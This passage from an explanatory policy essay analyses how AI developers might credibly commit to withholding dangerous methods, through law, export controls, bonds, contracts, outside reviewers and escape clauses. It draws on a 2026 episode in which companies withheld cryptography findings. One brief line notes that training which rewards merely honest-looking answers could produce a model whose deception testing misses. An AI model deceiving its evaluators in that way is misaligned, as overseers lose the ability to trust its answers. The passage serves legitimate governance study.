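A government could ban the publication of certain methods instead of relying on the developer's promises. This is difficult in the United States, because the First Amendment's protection of free speech makes courts very reluctant to allow a "prior restraint", an order that blocks something before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would damage national security.

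The government has come closest to stopping publication where the danger was specific. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen worked it out. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. In the model, the letter sharply reduced *m*, the share of the harm that withholding prevents.

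Encryption is a closer parallel to AI methods. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that this licensing scheme was a prior restraint that violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did. The question remains partly open, but a licence requirement for AI papers would face a similar challenge.

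Secrecy orders are a narrower power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm national security, and several thousand such orders are in force. An applicant who publishes anyway can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device he had designed, but the government withdrew the order within months after he and his university protested. The Act is of little use against AI developers because it applies only when somebody seeks a patent, and a company can keep its training method as a trade secret instead.

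Courts are much more willing to enforce silence that someone has agreed to than silence the government imposes. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed an agreement to let the agency review anything he wrote about its work, but he published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book because he had skipped the review, even though the government had not claimed in the case that the book contained classified information. A developer that wants to bind itself can likewise sign away a freedom to publish that the government would struggle to take from it.

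### Publishing before the rules arrive

Export controls can encourage a developer to publish. The US Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends listed technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national in the United States. But these rules do not cover technology that is available to the public, with a few exceptions, mainly for encryption software. If the department listed a training method, a developer would need a licence to email it to an engineer in Shanghai but could post it publicly online without one.

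In January 2025 the Biden administration applied the same principle to model weights. Its rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not weights that a developer had published. A company could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

China's commerce ministry included a similar exemption when it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the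 Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A Chinese company that hopes to sell a listed method abroad therefore has some reason to publish it while the list is still a draft.

In the base case of the model of a developer's temptation to publish, the temptation is 4 and the developer gains 6 if its promise to stop is believed. If publishing also frees the developer from licences that would cost it 2, the temptation rises to 6. That cancels the gain, so the promise is worth nothing to the developer even on the day it makes it, and a penalty of 4 is no longer enough to deter it from publishing.

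There are good reasons for these exemptions. A licence does nothing to stop the spread of a method that everyone has read, and American officials would have trouble defending a control on public papers in court. But a government could narrow them. It could exempt what was public on the day it proposed the control, or what somebody other than the applicant had published, so that nobody could escape the licence by rushing out a paper. (In the United States this would bring back the free-speech problem, since the developer would then need permission to publish.)

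The EU's exemption is better designed, because it stops rewarding openness at roughly the point where openness becomes dangerous. Developers that release a model's weights under a free licence, and publish information on its architecture and use, can skip some of the documentation duties, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. But a developer that loses the exemption is still free to publish.

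### The cryptography findings of 2026

In late 2026, the leading American developers withheld dangerous findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, although no published law required them to. Anthropic had been publishing in this area, and in July it described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, one on a proposed digital-signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use at the time, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

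In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and that newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, did not share them.

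By then, *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency, the US government's main code-breaking agency, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. But two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and one of them said Anthropic's pause had been in place since October (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026)). Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement.

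Reuters' sources said the agency was also considering firmer rules, which might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance would work somewhat like Snepp's agreement, since holders sign a promise not to disclose secrets. But one source said a clearance requirement might cut some foreign cryptographers off from their own work.

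Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, objected to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported caution in disclosing discoveries that could threaten systems in use, particularly while their owners need time to protect them, but she thought slowing discovery was a separate matter. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and an adversary can make the same discovery whether or not American companies are looking for it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field, but her view is also standard among cryptographers.

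Her distinction matters for promises to stop publishing because a company that withholds a result but keeps working gives up some credit, while one that also stops the work may lose its lead. One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If outsiders demand that a company stop the work as well as withhold the result, they make the promise much harder to keep.

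Altman accepted the government's role. He told a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the agency's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. His argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay, because even a few months would give banks and software makers time to move to the newer standards.

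### Would the same approach work for training methods?

Withholding the findings was fairly easy in the cryptography case. The danger was specific and obvious, since criminals might learn how to break encryption that people were using. Only a few companies were known to have the findings, and they had reported them to the government, which asked for restraint. The secrecy could also end once enough organisations had replaced the weak systems.

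The companies also had a lot at stake themselves. They rely on the same encryption as everyone else, and planned to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. If the developer in the base case gives harm a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1, because some of it would fall on its own systems, and withholding prevents 80% of the harm instead of half, the temptation falls from 4 to −7.4. Such a company would withhold the finding without having promised anything, so the case doesn't show that a company will keep a promise it has come to regret.

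They could also get some of the credit by announcing that their models had found the weaknesses, while withholding the mathematics. Similarly, a developer could get some credit for a training method by releasing benchmark scores without describing how the method works.

In other respects, a training method is a harder case. The same method might help a hospital, a rival company and someone designing a pathogen, so it is difficult to identify the victim or when publication would become safe. Replacing a vulnerable system would not make the method harmless. Hundreds of staff may know parts of it, and other companies may have worked out something similar. An official who asked a company to suppress it would also need to understand why this method was dangerous when the many others in an ordinary training run were not.

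Government requests are therefore most likely to work for a narrow class of methods that pose a specific danger, such as a technique that mainly improves a model's ability to design pathogens. For general methods that make models more capable, commercial secrecy will probably limit publication more than any official request, as long as secrecy remains profitable.

Private arrangements between companies and an intelligence agency also give outsiders poor evidence of whether developers keep their promises. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, an arrangement he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency might know exactly whether a developer has kept a promise to withhold something, but an employee or donor who relied on that promise could not find out.

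### Bonds, reviewers and contracts

A developer that doesn't want to wait for legislation can bind itself by contract. The simplest device is a forfeitable bond, much like the bet that Schelling's house buyer made:

1. The developer deposits a sum with an independent agent.
2. A contract lists the kinds of method that the developer may not publish, and names an arbitrator.
3. If the developer publishes such a method, anyone can report it, and the arbitrator decides whether the contract covers it.
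4. If it does, the agent pays the money to a third party. If the developer keeps its promise until an agreed date, it gets the money back with interest.

Breaches would be easy to discover because they would be public, so disputes would be about whether the agreement covered what was published. In the base case, a bond of 4 is enough if the arbitrator always recognises a breach. If the arbitrator has only an 80% chance of recognising one, the bond must be 5. With the same 80% chance, the bond must be 8 if rivals have published nearly equivalent methods, because the temptation to publish then rises to 6.4.

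The bond has the same weakness that Schelling saw in the buyer's bet, which is that the recipient can agree to cancel it. Suppose a charity will receive the bond of 5 if the developer publishes. A developer that keeps its word pays the charity nothing, so the charity gains by accepting 1 to release the developer from the contract. The developer gains too, because it pays 1 to publish, which is worth 4 to it. One way to prevent this is to split the money among dozens of recipients and require all of them to agree to any release.

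American courts often refuse to enforce, as a penalty, a payment for breach of contract that far exceeds a reasonable estimate of the other party's loss. A charity loses nothing when a developer publishes a dangerous paper, since the harm falls on other people. The developer could therefore break its promise and then try to recover the deposit in court.

A statute can avoid that problem. Since 1977, US law has made coal companies post a bond before they open a surface mine, and they get it back only after restoring the land. Without the bond, a company would have little reason to pay for restoration once the coal was gone, and a developer's promise has the same weakness. No AI developer appears to have posted a bond against publishing, so for now such a bond is only a proposal.

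An outside reviewer with a veto would act before publication. The developer's contract would require researchers to send the reviewer any paper, code or talk on the listed subjects, perhaps 30 days before release. The reviewer would read the draft, ask questions and either clear it or block it, with its reasons kept on file. To find breaches, the reviewer would compare everything the company published with the list of cleared items. The arbitrator's job would be much simpler because any uncleared item would be a breach, even if it turned out to be harmless, just as Snepp broke his agreement by failing to submit his book.

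METR and other evaluators have already had about the level of access at Anthropic that an outside reviewer would need, but they have no power over its papers. At present, developers tend to influence what evaluators publish instead, since Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought control over what evaluators publish about them.

Biologists have tried advisory review. In late 2011 a US government advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board had no veto, and a few months later it reversed itself and supported publication of revised papers. A reviewer for an AI developer would need a fixed term and a guaranteed budget, so that the company could not replace the reviewer with someone more agreeable after an unwelcome decision.

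Finally, a developer could make its promise to a funder. A foundation could give a grant, or a cloud provider could supply cheap computing power, under a written contract that required repayment if the developer published any method the contract listed. The contract would define the breach and the repayment, and would give the funder a clear right to sue. This would have helped Musk, who had to argue from old emails about what OpenAI had promised in return for his donations.

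If the contract has only a repayment clause, the developer might publish anyway and repay the money. The contract should also require the developer to notify the funder before releasing anything on the listed subjects, so that the funder can ask a court to stop the release. A court can do very little once a paper is online. State attorneys general obtained a similar right to advance notice from OpenAI, though it covers changes to the company's mission rather than papers.

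Investors would be unreliable enforcers, because they can waive the clause whenever they expect publication to raise the value of their shares. A government that buys AI services would be better placed to enforce such a clause. Its procurement contract could require the developer to certify each year that it had published no listed method without clearance. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies about meeting an important condition in order to get paid can owe three times what the government lost, and an employee who exposes the lie can receive a share of the money. Confidentiality terms are already common in contracts between AI companies and their partners, but they protect the partners' secrets. Terms that require a developer to withhold its own methods for the public's safety are still mostly an idea.

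The doctrine of promissory estoppel lets American courts enforce some promises made without a contract, if someone reasonably relied on them and lost out. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a source from suing newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then printed his name. He later won $200,000 under the doctrine. A researcher who turned down other jobs because a developer had promised to withhold dangerous methods might try the same argument. But the promise must be clear and definite, which the OpenAI Charter's forecast of less publishing is not.

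### Binding every developer at once

A bond or private contract binds only the company that signs it, so a developer that fears careless rivals may refuse to sign. A law can bind all developers. In the earlier example of two developers with the same method, a company would hold back only if it was at least 60% sure its rival would too. It could be much more confident of that if both faced the same penalty.

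This is part of the appeal of the legislation Dario Amodei outlined in November 2026. Besides the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. These measures are mainly about developing models, not publishing papers. But evaluators inside several companies would know which methods each was holding back. They could confirm that a silent rival was keeping its side of an agreement, which outsiders can't do now.

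The timing of Amodei's request also matters, because he asked for the law before its rules would constrain developers most. A developer that expects to be tempted later has reason to support a binding rule now, just as Strotz had his university hold back part of his salary. But Anthropic can still lobby for exceptions when the rule becomes burdensome, so Amodei's support in 2026 is weak evidence of what the company will want in 2029.

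David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would use regulation to serve themselves. Leading developers can afford evaluators and long risk assessments more easily than a start-up, and they would probably help write the details.

The objection is much stronger against a ban on publishing training methods than against a compulsory wait before training the next model, which would slow the leading companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already keep most of their methods secret, so they would lose little from a ban, while universities and companies such as DeepSeek, which compete partly by publishing, would lose a great deal. The ban would also stop former employees and smaller rivals from revealing methods that the leaders want to keep secret.

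A narrower law would give the leading developers less of an advantage. It could cover only methods that an independent evaluator had linked to a specific danger, and let anyone affected challenge the finding. The evaluator could also rule that the leading developers' commercially valuable methods were safe for others to publish. If those developers supported the law, including that provision, it would be harder to accuse them of regulatory capture.

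## When would binding in advance do more harm than good?

A bond or law strong enough to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous method will also stop it from publishing a harmless one that somebody wrongly thought dangerous. Years may pass before the promise takes effect, and by then the developer may have learned that its tests exaggerated the danger, that defences have improved, or that outsiders need the method to repair a fault. A rigid promise prevents it from acting on any of this.

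### Commitment against flexibility

Economists have studied this problem mostly in the context of saving. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) considered people who expect to be tempted to overspend but also to learn more about what they need. These people would do best to give up all their later choices if temptation were the only problem, and to keep every choice open if only the new information mattered. Even with both, they could bind themselves without loss if an outsider could verify the information, because they could write a contract that depended on it. The difficulty arises because only the person who feels the temptation knows whether the extra spending is justified.

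The best rule in this model always includes a minimum level of saving. In the simplest version, people choose freely above the minimum, and everyone who would like to save less saves exactly the minimum. Amador and colleagues explain that the people most eager to spend would, if free to choose, spend more than their earlier selves would have approved under any circumstances, so letting them choose has no value. Flexibility is worth less when temptation is strong and more when people might learn a lot.

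A developer could bind itself only for methods above a stated level of danger and stay free to decide whether to publish the rest. A promise that covered every advanced method would remove that freedom even where giving in to the temptation to publish would do little harm.

### An escape clause with a price

Suppose that a test raises an alarm about a training method. If the alarm is true, the base case of the temptation model applies, and withholding the method prevents harm of 30 (*m* = 0.5 and *H* = 60). If it is false, the method is harmless, and withholding it costs society 20 because hospitals, universities and other companies go without something useful. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is false. Compared with publishing, a fixed rule against publication is worth

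30(1 − *p*) − 20*p*

to society. This is positive when *p* is below 0.6. Above that, society would be better off without the rule.

An escape clause could let the developer publish if it pays a fee of 5 into a public fund. In a true alarm the temptation is 4, which is less than the fee, so the developer keeps its promise. In a false alarm *H* is 0 and the temptation is 10 − 3 = 7, so it pays and publishes. The fee only moves money from the developer to the public, so society as a whole loses nothing by it.

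| Chance that the alarm is false | Always publish | Fixed rule | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 15 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −5 | 9 |

The developer should prefer the escape clause too. With a fixed promise, it loses 4 + 3*p* on average, which exceeds the 6 it gains from being believed once *p* passes two-thirds. With the clause, it loses 4 + *p*, which is at most 5.

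All this assumes that the developer knows whether the alarm is true. If it can only estimate the chance, *q*, that the alarm is false, its expected temptation is 4 + 3*q*, and it will pay the fee and publish whenever *q* is above one-third. Society wants it to publish only when *q* is above 0.6, so between those values it publishes when it shouldn't. A fee of 5.8 would correct this, since 4 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.8, but nobody could calculate it so exactly in advance. If all the stakes double by the time the promise falls due, the temptation in a true alarm is 8, and neither fee will stop the developer from publishing. The contract should therefore tie the fee to something that grows with the company, such as its revenue.

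In a model of central banking that Susanne Lohmann published in 1992, a government appoints a cautious central banker like Rogoff's but can still dismiss the banker, though doing so would hurt it politically. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains that in extreme circumstances the banker gives way just enough to avoid dismissal. The government therefore gets some flexibility in a crisis without dismissing the banker or suffering the political damage.

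A review committee that a developer could overrule only by badly damaging its public reputation might give way under extreme pressure, as the central bank does in Lohmann's model. In that model, the pressure becomes extreme when the economy has suffered a severe shock and a looser policy would do some good. The committee, however, would be responding to how badly the company wanted to publish, and a developer might press hardest when the most prestige or money was at stake, even if the method was dangerous.

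Checking the facts avoids this weakness. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied a principal who sets a limit for a better-informed agent and can pay for an audit of what the agent knows. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the agent choose freely up to the limit and request an audit to go beyond it. Even when audits are very cheap, the best rule doesn't audit every case, which suggests that a developer shouldn't need approval for routine papers.

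Suppose an outside evaluator classifies alarms correctly 90% of the time, and half of all alarms are false. If the developer publishes only what the evaluator clears, society gains 12.5 on average, compared with 5 under the fixed rule. The evaluation is worth having if it costs less than the difference, 7.5.

The wording of the exception also matters. Halac and Yared note that until 2010, Germany could depart from its budget rule if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which a government could find in most recessions. The later version refers to natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve its use. An escape clause for "changed circumstances" would be as loose as the older German one.

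It also helps if the people watching can recognise a good excuse. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed its money supply targets and explained why to the specialists who followed it. Lohmann argues that its reputation survived because those specialists, unlike most voters, could tell a justified miss from a broken promise. But specialists usually have less power to punish than voters. Similarly, AI evaluators could judge a developer's excuse but couldn't do much about a bad one.

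### Binding a company that would have stayed closed anyway

The case for binding is weakest when commercial interest already keeps dangerous methods secret. In the earlier case where secrecy is worth 9, the developer withholds a dangerous method without any promise, so a fixed rule prevents no harm. In a false alarm, its temptation to publish is 1, so it would share the harmless method if it were free to. The rule stops it, and society loses 20. The escape clause doesn't help, because the developer would have to give up 5 to gain 1.

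OpenAI and Google may be close to this position with their main training methods today. A binding promise would still protect against a change in their circumstances, like the one that led Alibaba to reopen. Whether that protection outweighs the harm of binding depends on how often alarms are false and how likely each company is to change course.

### Who finds the faults in a secret method?

Even a correct decision to withhold a method does some harm, and the most important harm may be to safety. Outsiders who can't see how a developer trains its models can't point out what is wrong with the training. They also can't help make the models more capable, but Bostrom thought the loss to safety might be greater. A developer constantly gets objective feedback on what its system can do and much less on whether the system is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outside researchers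 also have less commercial reason than the developer to concentrate on capabilities.

In *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay on military technology, the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) explained how secrecy protects mistakes. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished errors", in which powerful people have a reputational, financial or political stake. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute usually becomes political, and the more powerful side tends to win. A safety technique that a company's founders had invented and advertised would be a cherished error if it did not work.

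One of Kantrowitz's examples was cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected that open research by a few mathematicians might reveal to other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if those countries' secret programmes could miss what a few academics would find, the agency's could too.

He also made a broader claim, that secrecy gradually corrupts an organisation as its members learn to use it for their own advancement. He accepted that secrecy can work for a short time, as it did in the scientific organisations of the Second World War, whose staff brought open habits with them. But he gave few examples and little evidence of the long decline. Critics have since asked why private companies, which routinely keep unfinished products secret, don't decay in the way he predicted. By the mid-1970s, after two decades of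 secret work, the National Security Agency apparently understood differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, about 15 years before academics published it. His point about cherished errors doesn't depend on the broader claim and is more convincing.

A developer that withholds its methods can reduce this harm by letting outsiders test its models. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues from experience in computer security that products become more robust when independent researchers can examine them. It also reports that many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage such work. A promise to withhold methods would do less harm if the developer relaxed those terms at the same time.

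Testing won't catch every problem. If a training method rewards a model for answers that merely look honest, testers may see only honest-looking answers. Someone outside the company would have to read the method to suspect a problem.

### Power and pretexts

A company that withholds a powerful method can still use it. If several leading developers did this, the public would be safer from criminals but more dependent on those developers. Publishing would reduce that dependence only partly. Bostrom pointed out that when everyone has the same algorithms, access to computing power and data matters more, and access to computing power depends mostly on existing wealth. Publishing a training method that needs a billion-dollar data centre would mainly help other large companies and governments.

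How much a promise to withhold research concentrates power depends on what the promise covers. A company gains little influence over anyone by withholding a technique that mainly helps people design pathogens, but it could gain a great deal by withholding every method that makes models more capable. It could share such methods with a few rivals and public bodies under strict security, but that would also make the race between the company and those rivals closer.

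A safety promise can also give a company a respectable excuse for secrets it would have kept anyway. Kantrowitz cited President Reagan's 1982 order on classified information, which forbade officials to classify anything to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. He read the list as a guide to what people actually use secrecy for. A developer could adopt a similar list and record whether it withheld each paper because it was dangerous or because it was commercially valuable. It could still keep trade secrets, but it couldn't claim to be keeping them for safety. Kantrowitz warned that abuses spread when nobody enforces such a ban, so an outsider would need to check the recorded reasons.

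### Triggers that fire too early or never

OpenAI came to regard its caution over GPT-2 as a false alarm, and a binding trigger in 2019 might have kept that model closed for much longer than nine months. A trigger can also fail to fire when it should, either because its test has become obsolete or because the results stay ambiguous for years while staff face pressure, as Karnofsky described, to conclude that their models haven't crossed a threshold.

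AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, recommends that developers make commitments conditional on warning signs, so that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on what would count as danger. It also advises them to explain what they plan to do in various situations, but to keep those plans separate from binding commitments. A developer could follow this advice by binding itself only for dangers it can already test for, and describing only plans for the rest. It would then be free to decide how to respond to dangers nobody has foreseen, which may be the worst.

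The promise should also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. It may never take effect if the developer is allowed to publish until someone proves danger, but it will often take effect too early if the developer must withhold until someone proves safety. With the numbers above, withholding is the better default as long as the chance of a false alarm is below 0.6. That limit rises if the developer can correct a mistake later. For example, if a temporary hold does society 5 units of harm in a false alarm, instead of 20, and further tests show whether the alarm was false before the hold ends, the limit rises to about 0.86.

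### Closing in part, or for a time

A temporary hold is one of several ways to keep some of the benefits of openness. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that researchers with hazardous material announce at once that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen or defences exist. Computer security already works partly like this, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites work by Arora, Telang and Xu on how long to wait before disclosing a software flaw.

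How long a developer should delay publishing a training method depends on whom the delay holds back. A year's embargo might set a criminal group back the full year but a well-funded laboratory only a few weeks. Delay also weakens the promise not to publish, because a developer that wants to publish only has to wait. If the developer can extend the embargo itself, it faces the temptation to publish at every deadline.

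Letting vetted reviewers read the method addresses the worry about hidden faults and, partly, the worry about pretexts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes terms under which evaluators inside a company keep editorial control of their report, while the company has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions. An exit clause could let the company block the findings, but the public would still learn the review's purpose and dates. If companies used the clause mostly to hide bad news, readers would soon treat a blocked report as a warning.

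The public then has to trust reviewers it didn't choose to judge a method it can't see. Each reviewer might also leak the method. If 20 reviewers each have an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%. A smaller group would be less likely to leak the method but more likely to share the developer's blind spots.

A developer can also keep its methods secret while publishing what its models can do and what risks they pose. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which helps society prepare but may intensify the race. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers who build a system they believe is conscious share what they have learned but generally not the full technical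 details, because others might copy the system and mistreat it.

Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this with their cryptography findings, but the distinction is harder to maintain for a training method. A useful account of a fault may have to describe the training that caused it, and rivals who learn that a method works know where to look. A promise that depends on such an unclear distinction is less credible, because the developer can call almost any paper a report on risks.

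Finally, a promise can include expiry dates, which limit the damage from an outdated trigger and fit Kantrowitz's view that secrecy works best for a short time. But if the whole promise expires on a known date, a developer can postpone a dangerous paper until the day after, and its fear of losing trust will fade as the date approaches. It is safer to set a date for each withheld item and keep the promise itself in force. When an item's date arrived, an outside reviewer would decide whether to keep it secret, and it would stay secret until the reviewer ruled. This weakens the promise's credibility less than the other arrangements do, but a developer could still get its way by underfunding the reviewer or wearing it down with appeals.
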